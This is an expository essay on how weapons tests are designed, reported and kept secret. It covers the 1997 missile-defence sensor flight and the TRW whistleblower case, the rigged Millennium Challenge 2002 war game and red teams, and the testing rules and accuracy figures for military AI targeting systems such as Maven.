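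The August report described the warm detectors, the noise and the false alarms in its main text, but its summary called the sensor's performance "excellent", and the contractors called the test a "success". Boeing told GAO that it knew of no other sensor that could have collected any useful data at such temperatures. Experts from Utah State University hired by GAO found that the extra heat had shortened the detection distance by only about 7% and had not ruined the sensor, but they did not examine whether the measurements were good enough to identify a warhead. "Excellent" may be fair praise for a sensor that keeps working when its cooling fails, but a busy official could easily have taken it to mean that the sensor had worked as designed. Godfrey, who cleared the reviewing scientists of misconduct, still considered the claims by officials and contractors that the flight had demonstrated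 discrimination "overly broad".

### The engineer who objected

Schwartz's dispute with TRW began before the flight and concerned a different piece of software. TRW hired her in September 1995, and she helped evaluate a planned addition, the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. TRW hoped to use one to extract an extra feature from each object's signal. In February 1996 Schwartz told TRW that the filter had failed in tests, and demanded that the company inform the Pentagon and Rockwell, whose part of the project Boeing later took over. TRW fired her in March.

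In April 1996 she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf for defrauding it and keep a share of any money recovered. She later added the accusation that TRW had misrepresented the results of the 1997 flight.

TRW removed the filter in October 1996, saying it needed more computing power than the kill vehicle had. In November Nichols Research, a company that gave the program office technical support, reported that the filter was unlikely to improve the software. It needed a great deal of advance knowledge about the signal, and noise easily disrupted it. This partly supported Schwartz, but Nichols had pieced its copy together from various documents because the program office was limiting contact with the competing contractors. In 1998, after talking to TRW's engineers, Nichols added several stages of processing, and the filter performed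 well against simple threats. Nichols's engineers admitted they did not fully understand why the change had helped. Schwartz may therefore have been right about the version she tested but wrong about what the filter could eventually do.

### Two reviews that used the contractors' data

The Justice Department had to decide whether to join the lawsuit, and it asked the Pentagon's criminal investigators to look into the allegations. Nichols and a panel of scientists then examined TRW's main software.

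Nichols read the program line by line, ran 13 cases supplied by TRW and got much the same results. It then created more cases, for a total of 48, and the software met Boeing's requirement in 45. All were simulations of simple threats, easier than the set of objects in the 1997 flight. In every case Nichols gave the software perfect advance knowledge of what the warhead and decoys would look like, which the engineers openly acknowledged. The 45 successes show that the software could identify objects when it had exact descriptions of them. That ability is necessary but not sufficient for use against an enemy, who would not provide those descriptions.

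Nichols had planned to run the software on the real signals as well. It already had the program and the raw data, and its engineers told GAO that the job would take about two weeks once they had some further information. They never did it, and said this was because they lacked the resources.

The lead criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective because it worked for the program office. The program office therefore turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, an advisory group drawn from government-funded research centres. The group chose five scientists, two of them from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They were given two months but took about eight.

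The team wrote its own version of the software's main functions, which was a stronger check than rerunning TRW's code. But it worked from signals that Boeing and then TRW had already processed, and it received only the third of them that TRW had used. For the predictions, it relied on 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. The team got essentially the same results as TRW and concluded that the software was well designed, though fragile if the predictions did not match the real objects.

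The team was likely to agree with TRW whether or not TRW's claim was sound. It could have caught a mistake in TRW's calculation of features or its ranking of objects, but not an error in the hand tracking, the earlier processing or the simulations, because its own results would have contained the same error. GAO therefore concluded that neither review had definitively proved or disproved that the software picked out the mock warhead. GAO did not repeat the analysis itself, because it lacked the engineers and computers.

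A member of the team defended the use of the contractors' data by saying that Schwartz had not accused them of tampering with the raw measurements or using improper predictions. That is a fair answer to a charge of negligence, since the team had a narrow task and a short deadline, but it does not make the results more independent. The team's report also failed to mention that the sensor had been too warm and noisy. The two Lincoln Laboratory scientists said they had written the report for about ten people who already knew this. Godfrey accepted their explanation but thought the report should have discussed the sensor anyway. Other people, including government lawyers, later relied on the report.

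In March 1999 the Justice Department, relying mainly on the two reviews, decided not to join the lawsuit. It also had advice from two Army legal offices. The first said that the Army did not regard the bills for TRW's work as false claims, because a research contract required only "best efforts". The second recommended against joining and cited conversations with the investigators, but the lead investigator told GAO that he had made no such recommendation. The second office's attorney on the case had read neither review.

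The lead investigator still believed that TRW had misrepresented its software, and the Pentagon's criminal investigators recommended a second independent panel. The head of the missile defence program declined, saying the matter had been studied enough. Godfrey later also faulted the investigator for relying mainly on a scientist with a strong interest in the outcome. Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO they would have chosen a panel with both critics and supporters of the program. They thought the team's members were insiders who were unlikely to be very critical. The official who had asked for the review replied that he wanted people who already knew the subject and could start at once. A mixed panel would probably have taken longer and cost more, and without the raw data it would have faced the same limit.

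### The question GAO answered

Two members of Congress, Howard Berman and Charles Grassley, asked GAO to examine Schwartz's allegations. GAO reported in 2002 that Boeing and TRW had disclosed the flight's key results and limitations to the project office, the part of the program office that managed Boeing's contract. It based this finding on four documents taken together.

- On 13 August 1997 the contractors reported that the software had distinguished the mock warhead, and gave none of the main problems.
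- On 22 August they described the heat, the noise and the false alarms.
- In December they added the low probability of detection, the inconsistent calibration and the rising rank of one decoy.
- On 1 April 1998, more than nine months after the flight, they disclosed that TRW had used about a third of the signals.

The April document answered questions from the project office, Nichols and the criminal investigators. Officials at the project office and Nichols told GAO that the contractors had explained everything orally in late August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of the conversation. The project office did not tell others in the Pentagon about the problems. Its deputy manager explained that his office was the one responsible for the contract. The office considered the faults normal for an early test and easy to correct.

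GAO therefore had good grounds for saying that the contractors had not, in the end, concealed the results from the people supervising them. But Congress had originally asked whether TRW or anyone else had falsified or covered up data. In a letter to Berman, Walker (2003), the head of GAO, explained that his staff had changed the question because a court was considering the same one in Schwartz's case. He added that they had found no evidence of wrongdoing, and that he knew of no major weapon program that had ended because of the first of more than 20 planned tests.

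Auditors have a legitimate reason to avoid prejudging a trial, but the change mattered because a contractor can disclose a weakness to its supervisors and still exaggerate the result to everyone else. According to Godfrey, one of the GAO report's authors accused the agency in 2005 of suppressing evidence that the contractor had made false statements and manipulated data. GAO strongly denied the accusation.

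Both sides read more into the GAO report than it contained. In the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, TRW said GAO had found that the company had "neither withheld or manipulated key data". GAO had found that TRW eventually disclosed the main limitations, but GAO declined to vouch for the company's claims about the software. The article also said that the kill vehicle could not distinguish the mock warhead from decoys, which GAO had not found either.

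### State secrets in court and at MIT

Schwartz continued her lawsuit alone. In 2003 the court dismissed it, partly because the Pentagon refused to provide classified documents. The government relied on the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a court if disclosure would endanger national security.

Berman and Grassley had written to the attorney general to object. In a press release from Congressman Howard Berman's office, *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003), Berman argued that GAO's report was unclassified and that the Pentagon had reviewed it before publication. A court could therefore have heard at least some of the allegations without secret evidence. The objection is reasonable for the temperature, the false alarms and the missing signals, which GAO's report covers in detail. But the report omits the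 required precision and the objects' infrared signatures, which TRW might have needed to defend itself. The dismissal left open whether TRW had made false claims, because no court had weighed the evidence.

Schwartz's separate suit against Raytheon ended the same way. In *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because she had not shown that the parties could argue the case without privileged material.

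Secrecy delayed the inquiry at MIT for years. Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who had criticised Patriot, learned of Schwartz's claims and analysed the flight himself. In May 2000 he wrote to the White House that simple decoys could defeat the system and that the program office and its contractors had tampered with data to hide this. The Pentagon classified parts of the letter, and the FBI and GAO both found that it had acted properly. The FBI added that Postol had believed the information was unclassified, and that his dispute with the Pentagon over decoys was scientific rather than criminal.

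Postol also told MIT that the Phase One team's report was fraudulent. MIT appointed a professor to look into this. He first saw no need for a formal investigation, but changed his mind after Postol objected to the draft. His final report, in 2002, listed six open issues, including the silence about the sensor and the use of only part of the data. MIT says the Missile Defense Agency, which ran the program by then, classified both the team's report and MIT's inquiry report, and refused to let MIT's investigators see them. The agency's director regarded Postol's allegations as old challenges in a new form.

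Postol maintained that MIT could have gone ahead without classified material. An article in The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, argued that the inquiry's findings were unclassified and that MIT's president had not told Senator Carl Levin, who was asking about the delay, that they were. Godfrey, who had seen the secret documents, judged them necessary.

One of the technical disputes supports him. Postol had insisted that the flight data contained no regular oscillation, so the team could not have found one with its Kalman filter. Godfrey's reviewers examined the signals and found an oscillation that was hard to see in the charts apparently available to Postol. Critics who have only part of the data will make some mistakes, and secrecy also keeps others from correcting them.

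The Pentagon finally opened its own investigation in early 2006. Godfrey, who directed an Air Force research office, and an adviser who had once headed the arms company Lockheed Martin interviewed nearly 50 people and reviewed more than 160 documents. Godfrey found flaws in the team's work but no misconduct. By then one important participant had died and memories had faded, and he criticised the Pentagon for the delay. MIT News' *Department of Defense report finds no basis for research misconduct charges* announced that MIT had cleared both scientists based on his report. His finding is credible, because misconduct requires intent or recklessness and he explained his reasoning on each issue. The delay was unfair to both the scientists and their critics, since neither side could use the classified evidence in public.

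### Choosing Raytheon without a comparison

The sensor flights were supposed to prepare for a contest between the two kill vehicles, but the contest never took place. In April 1998 the Pentagon hired Boeing to manage the whole missile defence system, which made Boeing responsible for choosing between Raytheon's kill vehicle and its own. Three months later, members of Boeing's kill vehicle team got hold of a confidential Raytheon plan for testing software. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003) describes how they analysed the plan, misled Boeing's lawyers and kept using it for weeks.

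Raytheon would not agree to continue under these conditions, and the president was due to decide in June 2000 whether to deploy the system. Boeing's managers, with the Pentagon's consent, gave Raytheon the work in December 1998. The government had spent about $800 million on the two designs, but nobody formally compared them, and GAO could find no record of why Raytheon's was chosen. Both decision-makers said that either kill vehicle was advanced enough for further flight tests, though neither vehicle had yet attempted an intercept.

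### Secret targets and a disputed score

The later flights with Raytheon's kill vehicle were attempts to hit a mock warhead. Postol had alleged that the program office reduced the number of decoys in these tests to hide the weakness of its sensors. GAO's companion report, also titled *Missile Defense* (2002), gives a different reason. An independent panel had advised that hitting a warhead in space was hard enough without decoys, and after a long internal debate the program manager settled on a single large balloon as the decoy for the early tests. This is a sensible way to develop a difficult machine, but anyone judging what a successful interception proves needs to know that the test was simplified in this way.

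In 2002 the Missile Defense Agency began classifying the details of its targets and decoys, arguing that an enemy could use them to design better decoys. This is plausible, since TRW's software compared objects with stored descriptions. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon test office, replied that the tests were still too simple to reveal much. As a compromise, the agency could have published how many decoys flew and whether the kill vehicle was given descriptions of them in advance, while keeping their infrared signatures secret.

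The agency stopped publishing its flight-test schedule in 2018, apart from the safety notices that keep ships and aircraft out of the way. An enemy can use a schedule to work out when to watch, but outsiders can also use it to notice when the agency postpones or drops a difficult test.

The overall results have remained public, but people still disagree about how to count them. From October 1999 to December 2023, the agency and its predecessor tried 21 times to intercept a target with the ground-based system that grew out of this program, and succeeded 12 times, or 57%. In one test the target rocket failed and the crew never launched an interceptor. Excluding it gives 12 out of 20, or 60%. The last four attempts, beginning in 2014, all succeeded, so an official could also truthfully report a perfect record since 2014.

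In October 2017 President Donald Trump said that American interceptors could knock out a missile 97% of the time. The test record does not support this figure for one interceptor, but the figure is close to the result of a common calculation for four. If each interceptor misses 40% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. Independence is doubtful, though, because a decoy that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool three others with the same sensor and software.

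In January 2025 Trump ordered Golden Dome, a planned defence of the whole country that includes interceptors in orbit. In May he promised that it would be operational before his term ended in January 2029, with a success rate "very close to 100%". Nobody had yet built the orbiting interceptors. In August 2025 CNN reported that the Pentagon was planning the first major test for late 2028, shortly before the presidential election. In November the Space Force awarded contracts for prototype interceptors without naming the companies. The Pentagon test office, which would normally judge the results, had lost much of its staff in May.

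Outsiders can learn from safety notices and rocket sightings that a Golden Dome test has taken place. To judge the result, they would also need to know how many decoys flew, what data on them the system had beforehand and when officials set the success criterion, all of which the Pentagon can classify.

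## Red teams and the Millennium Challenge war game of 2002

A red team is a group told to act as the adversary and try to make a system or plan fail. In a missile defence flight test, the government builds the interceptor and also chooses the decoys it will face. A red team would take that choice away from the people whose work is being tested. AI companies now also use the term for people who attack their models.

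A scripted test shows whether a plan works against expected moves, while a red team with free play can make unexpected ones and adapt when the plan changes. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, also recommends red teams to protect against bias, conflicts of interest and the inexperience of officials who change jobs every few years.

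The best-known American example is the war game Millennium Challenge 2002. It tested a concept of networked warfare called Rapid Decisive Operations, and the accompanying software aids, rather than an individual weapon.

### What the game was meant to prove

Congress ordered the game, and U.S. Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that developed ways for the armed services to fight together, spent two years and $250 million on it. About 13,500 people took part at 17 simulation sites and nine training sites from 24 July to 15 August 2002. The scenario was set in 2007 in a country resembling Iraq or Iran. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the American force of 350 people, called Blue, against an opposing force of 90, called Red, under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. A control group ran the game, ruled on the results and could intervene. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015)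 gives the fullest account, based on interviews with most of the senior officials.

Under the new concept, American commanders would use better information to win in weeks instead of months. They would combine military force with diplomatic and economic pressure, and choose each action for its effect on the enemy as a whole. Their main tool was Operational Net Assessment, which pooled intelligence from several agencies and was meant to predict how the enemy would respond to each action. Commanders and staff would also talk and exchange information on a shared network.

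At a briefing with General William Kernan, the head of the command, Major General Dean Cash told reporters that his directorate, which had developed these concepts, had also designed the experiment (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002).

Van Riper had reason to be wary. According to Zenko, in a game the year before, the control group told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried ballistic missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the game had supported its concepts. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, co-written by a member of the red team, says that after smaller trials, independent analysts had recommended scrapping the concepts, and that the command replaced those analysts with its own. When Van Riper complained about the 2001 game, officials promised him free play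 in the next one. Shortly before that game began, Kernan told reporters that Red had "the ability to win here".

### Ten minutes in the Gulf

Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender, and Van Riper concluded that an invasion was coming. President George W. Bush's administration had recently announced a policy of striking threats first, so Van Riper decided to strike Blue's fleet first. He sent sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights instead of radio, so Blue had little to intercept.

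Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. Bell later said Red had "sunk my damn navy". By Zenko's count, Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five to ten minutes. A Guardian report quoted in the comments on Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) gives the number as 16.

Missiles apparently did most of the damage in the battle, although the speedboats became the famous part of the story. Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which he wrote three days before the game ended, lists small boats among the assets that had "minimal effects". The National Security Archive (2024), however, presents the battle as a warning about low-tech warfare.

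Kernan blamed the simulation for much of the loss. The live ships had to stay in narrow lanes near the American coast to avoid commercial traffic. The computer copied their positions, which put the virtual fleet within sight of Red's shore, although the Navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because these kept firing at simulated airliners and merchant ships.

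These are good reasons not to treat the losses as a forecast, but correcting for one fault in the models saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had judged the damage for Van Riper's report. The officer then learned that the fault had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft, and removed every hit by such a missile. The officer did not move the fleet back over the horizon, however, so the full effect of the simulation's faults remains unknown.

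The faults do not explain why the attack surprised Blue's staff, who had useful evidence that their software did not help them interpret. Cash admitted that Operational Net Assessment had "failed". The controllers could see the attack coming, but the staff relying on the new aid had no idea. Bell suspected something, which Cash attributed to experience and constant discussion with other commanders. Van Riper quoted an intelligence assessment, dated nine days before the game began, that Red's aircraft seemed to be practising for a simultaneous missile strike on an important American ship. About two-thirds of the aircraft then flew a rehearsal the day before the attack, and Red saw no reaction from Blue.

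### Restoring the fleet and restricting Red

Real troops were waiting in North Carolina and California to practise landing by air and sea, and the Air Force could spare its C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. Without a Blue fleet, the landings would no longer fit the game. Kernan told the control group to refloat the ships. According to Van Riper's report, the final ruling was that four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and the controllers had based the losses on what Blue needed to continue.

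Refloating the fleet was reasonable, since the game had barely started and a simulation is useful partly because its players can fight a battle again. But the first result still had to count. According to War on the Rocks, the controllers restored the fleet several times, took away some of Red's capabilities each time, and broke a promise to include the earlier results in the analysis. The claim about the broken promise seems too strong, because the command's final report did describe the surprise attack. However, Jones found in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the report called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful".

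Red's commander also faced many restrictions. The table shows some of those that Van Riper recorded.

| What Red could not do | Reason |
|---|---|
| Attack American forces deploying to the Gulf before play began | Blue could not revise its orders during that period |
| Begin major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | The game had too few staff to run around the clock |
| Have terrorists shoot down a civilian aircraft used in the deployment | The computer handling the deployment had too little spare memory to change the plan |
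| Use chemical weapons | This did not fit the commander's character; later, Blue's response would have needed a higher classification than the game's |
| Defend all four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack them all, so the controllers had Red surrender two |
| Keep its commander hidden | Blue could not find him, so the controllers scripted his location until a planned raid killed him |

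A shortage of staff or computer memory is a practical limit, even if it helps one side. The islands and the hidden commander are more serious cases because the game had already produced a result that was bad for Blue, and the controllers replaced it.

The night rule also came to favor Blue. Zenko describes it as a ban on attacks by both sides, but Van Riper's report includes a control message of 29 July that allowed Blue to start combat on land and forbade Red to do so. Blue also had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to own by 2007. By Van Riper's figures, Blue's ships fired 117 interceptors at ballistic missiles, although the Navy would have had only 50 even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

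Before the landings, the controllers told Red not to fire on the transport aircraft and to put its air defences where Blue could destroy them. Under the plan in their messages, Red would switch on its radars so that Blue could find and bomb them, and the controllers would then turn off any that survived.

These orders reached Red through Van Riper's chief of staff, George Utter, a retired Army colonel whose regular boss was the exercise director. According to the Army Times story reproduced by Fabius Maximus, Van Riper found Utter giving the staff different instructions from his own on 29 July. Van Riper stepped down as commander so that Utter would not have to choose between his two bosses, and stayed on as an adviser.

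### Was the outcome scripted?

Van Riper accused the controllers of deciding the outcome in advance and working backwards from it. Kernan denied this "emphatically". He argued that Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise, a contest between two forces, when it was an experiment that had to examine certain concepts within a fixed time. He also said that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things".

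This argument has some merit. A real enemy would not know that the American transports had to leave after 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with nerve agent, a real Blue force could have waited or gone elsewhere, but the troops in California could not. Van Riper was also not a neutral witness, since he considered the concepts dangerous and, in Zenko's account, set out to win to expose their weaknesses. However, his report reproduces the controllers' own messages, and he rated several of the game's faults as minor.

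The summary of U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the game the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's concepts so far. But in a passage that Zenko quotes, the command acknowledged that it had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this had ensured a Blue victory. The public did not see the 752-page report for at least eight years.

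Kernan's better argument was that he cared less about who won than about how quickly a commander could gather intelligence, share it and plan. A scripted battle can test that. For example, Blue's commander kept in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders while flying across the country, using a system that cost about $500,000, and this success did not depend on how Red behaved.

A scripted battle cannot show whether Operational Net Assessment predicts what an enemy will do. Cash told reporters that the assessment had led Blue's commander to send a small force after a few key people instead of launching a large conventional attack. Van Riper, describing what appears to be the same operation, said that the control group had supplied the information and only afterwards tied it to the assessment's database. If he was right, the organisers were citing information they had supplied themselves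 as evidence that the assessment worked.

Zenko writes that officials claimed to have validated all 11 major concepts, but at the September briefing Kernan said that only two of the four main ones were ready to go forward. Operational Net Assessment and planning by effects were not ready, though he still expected planning by effects to become American doctrine. The opening attack had therefore taught the command something, but the scripting denied Blue a fair second trial that could have shown whether it had corrected the weakness. The Defense Science Board called the game "more demonstration than experiment".

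Secrecy made the dispute harder to settle. Van Riper had marked his report secret and given six copies to senior officials, who never responded. Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, requested it in 2013. The Pentagon consulted five agencies and took 11 years to release part of it. Van Riper told Jones that officials could have published the same redacted version the day after he wrote the report.

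The command also suffered from its own restrictions on its findings, which it had marked "For Official Use Only", a form of controlled unclassified information. A former member of its staff complained in a comment on the Fabius Maximus website that this left journalists with little except Van Riper's side of the story.

### Red teams that worked in secret

Other American red teams did secret work without a public quarrel. In 1992, advisers worried that the missile defence program was overlooking simple countermeasures, the devices an attacker might use to get past a defence. In response, the program's managers set up the Countermeasures Hands-On Program at an Air Force base in New Mexico. According to the Defense Science Board, about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees worked on each project. They received a problem but no classified information about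 the defence, then designed countermeasures, and often built them, with commercial software, ordinary machine tools and off-the-shelf electronics.

Their ignorance was useful because a foreign engineer without access to American secrets could probably build anything they could. By 2003 they had completed more than a dozen projects, and several of their devices had worked in flight tests. The board could not tell whether the program had much effect on the missile defences, but it noticed a general problem with red teams that worked apart from the designers. The designers planned for threats reported by intelligence agencies, and used the red teams' inventions mainly to evaluate the design later. The young engineers' work may have been used in the same way.

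The Navy gave its red team much more information. In the early 1970s, the Navy began a program to find ways the Soviet Union might detect or attack American missile submarines, which depend on staying hidden. The team could study the submarines in detail and consider any method that was physically possible and practical at sea, whether or not the Soviet Union was known to have it. It reported to a senior official who was outside the submarine program's management and could order corrections. The Navy's own submarine hunters could also use the findings.

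The board considered this program a success and attributed that to its independence, its steady funding and the quality of its staff. But it did not name any weakness the team had found or any change the Navy had made. Secrecy probably explains the omission, which leaves outsiders to rely on the board's judgement and on the fact that the Navy kept paying for the work for some 30 years.

The Air Force's red team offers slightly firmer evidence. It was independent of the offices developing the weapons, had money for its own field tests and suggested fixes for the faults it found. It counted itself successful when its data changed a program. The board gives one example, without naming the weapon, in which the Air Force limited the first production run and a later upgrade produced a better product.

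The young engineers' experience suggests that independence alone did not make a red team useful. The Defense Science Board concluded that a red team also needs regular contact with the people it is challenging, a senior official who protects it, and a procedure that requires someone to consider its findings while there is still time to act. Officers from Joint Forces Command told the board that red teams should start before anyone has staked a large budget and a career on a concept. Van Riper began Millennium Challenge with considerable independence but lost it when his chief of staff started taking orders from the exercise director.

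The board also warned that a red team loses the trust of decision-makers if it leaks its findings. This advice is sensible when the findings reach someone with the power to act, but less persuasive when the people who receive them also designed the test. Van Riper emailed his complaints to several colleagues before the game was over, and one of them evidently passed the message to the Army Times. Without that leak, for years the public would have had only the command's account of the game.

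## Military drones and AI targeting systems, 2017–2026

Most of what the public knows about the accuracy of military AI also comes from leaks and from statements by the companies that sell it. Since about 2017, the United States, Israel and other countries have used software that searches drone video, satellite images or phone records for possible targets. Developers gave a program many thousands of labelled examples instead of written rules for recognising, say, a tank. An automatic procedure then adjusted the program's internal numbers until its answers matched the labels. A program made this way is called a learned system.

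### Why learned systems are harder to test

A gun's performance usually changes gradually with conditions, so testers who have fired it at 0°C and 30°C can estimate its range at 15°C fairly well. A learned system can fail abruptly after a change that a person would barely notice, and even its developers do not know exactly which features of an image it relies on. If most of the tanks in its training images stood on sand, it may have learned partly to recognise sand.

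An ordinary test can miss this fault. Developers often set aside some of their labelled images to test the finished program. If these come from the same flights as the training images, the tanks in the test also stand on sand, and a high score is weak evidence that the program can recognise tanks in a forest or under snow. An enemy will also disguise its tanks with nets and paint, and set out dummies.

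The software also keeps changing after the test. A drone that attacks the wrong object on 1% of its missions would complete 300 missions without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). 300 clean missions are therefore good evidence that the error rate of the version that flew is below 1%. But an update that teaches the drone to recognise a new type of truck can change parameters it also uses to recognise buses, so a cautious tester would have to start the 300 missions again.

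Learned systems are in one way much easier to test than torpedoes, because testers can run a new version of a recognition program on a million stored images overnight at little cost. The difficulty is getting labelled images that resemble what the program would see in the next war.

### When 90% accurate means mostly wrong

A hypothetical program looks for mobile missile launchers. It recognises 90% of launchers and dismisses 90% of other vehicles. The developers test it on 1,000 images, half of which show launchers. The army then uses it over a region with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers.

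| | Test | War |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 500 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 500 | 9,900 |
| Launchers flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 50 | 990 |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are launchers | 90% | 8% |

The program's error rate is the same in the war as it was in the test, but about eleven of every twelve vehicles it flags are now not launchers, because the 10% error rate applies to 99 ordinary vehicles for every launcher. Statisticians call the proportion of real targets the base rate. Overall accuracy is a particularly poor measure when the base rate is low, since a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate over the same region.

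For at least half the flagged vehicles to be launchers, the program could wrongly flag no more than 90 of the 9,900 others, or 0.9%. A second check helps if it is independent. An analyst who was also right 90% of the time would pass 81 of the real launchers and 99 of the false ones, so 45% of the remaining flagged vehicles would be launchers. But an analyst who looks at the same blurred image may make the same mistakes as the program.

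Whether the program is useful depends on what the army does with its flags. It helps an analyst considerably, because he or she can find 90 of the 100 launchers by examining the 1,080 flagged vehicles instead of all 10,000. A drone that attacked every flagged vehicle would destroy 990 cars, buses and lorries along with the 90 launchers.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as Lawfare points out, but requires an extra review for some of them. Its 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. By this definition, neither the Mark 14 torpedo nor the Sergeant York gun was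 autonomous, because a person decided to fire at each target. Other governments may define the term differently, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition.

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks and fire only at objects such as missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt, even if they find, identify and rank the possible targets.

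The directive covers only weapon systems, so software that just recommends targets probably falls outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

The rules on testing cover more weapons than the rules on review. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both go through realistic developmental and operational tests against an adaptive enemy, however the Pentagon buys them. After the first operational test, the services must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. Some changes may require a new operational test of the whole system. The services must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on testing the AI itself.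 Tests must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system with new data.

As written, these rules address most of the difficulties of learned systems. The directive's definition of "failure" covers jamming, decoys and human error. The Army had left human error out of the Aquila drone's reliability requirement.

However, the directive sets no numerical thresholds. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" and reduce the risk of attacking the wrong target to "acceptable levels". Officials must therefore choose a success criterion for each weapon, and the public may never learn what it is. Several requirements also depend on the Pentagon's test office, which lost much of its staff in 2025.

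In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review at the request of any official who would otherwise conduct it. The weapon must still be tested, but senior officials no longer have to verify that the testing was adequate. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, reported that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. This may mean that the Pentagon had built nothing that needed it, or that the exemptions are very wide. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

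Officials have repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons have been through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The list may need to stay secret, but an annual count of reviews, approvals and waivers would reveal little to an enemy.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline for the update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) criticises earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but also calls for rigorous testing. It gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which the government will publish only "where appropriate".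 It also announces a classified annex.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that an enemy might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" into harming allies so that they would close their bases to American forces.

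In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed Pentagon official said the department maintains in its 2023 directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a human in the loop, and sets out how officials can approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human input. A commander who decides where and when to release such a weapon exercises judgment but does not approve each target. Just Security warned in July 2026 that people routinely confuse the terms for autonomy, and that this can lead to dangerous oversights.

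The Pentagon has also pressed its suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The June memorandum then directed agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system that troops depend on. An army has good reason not to want a supplier that can switch off its software during a war. But a supplier that can refuse is also one of the few parties outside the Pentagon that can object when it considers its product unfit for a particular use.

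### Maven's scores

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it but did not renew its contract in 2018, after employees protested. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and assign targets.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, reported that Maven's software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. This could mean that the software found 80% of the objects present or that 80% of its labels were correct, and the launcher example shows how much those two figures can differ.

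Later figures were less favorable. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. The developers had trained the system largely on images of deserts. These figures are fairly credible because they came from people with little reason to make Maven look bad. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, describes how the same corps helped develop the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. But nobody has published the test images or the scoring rules. The software has probably improved since then, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

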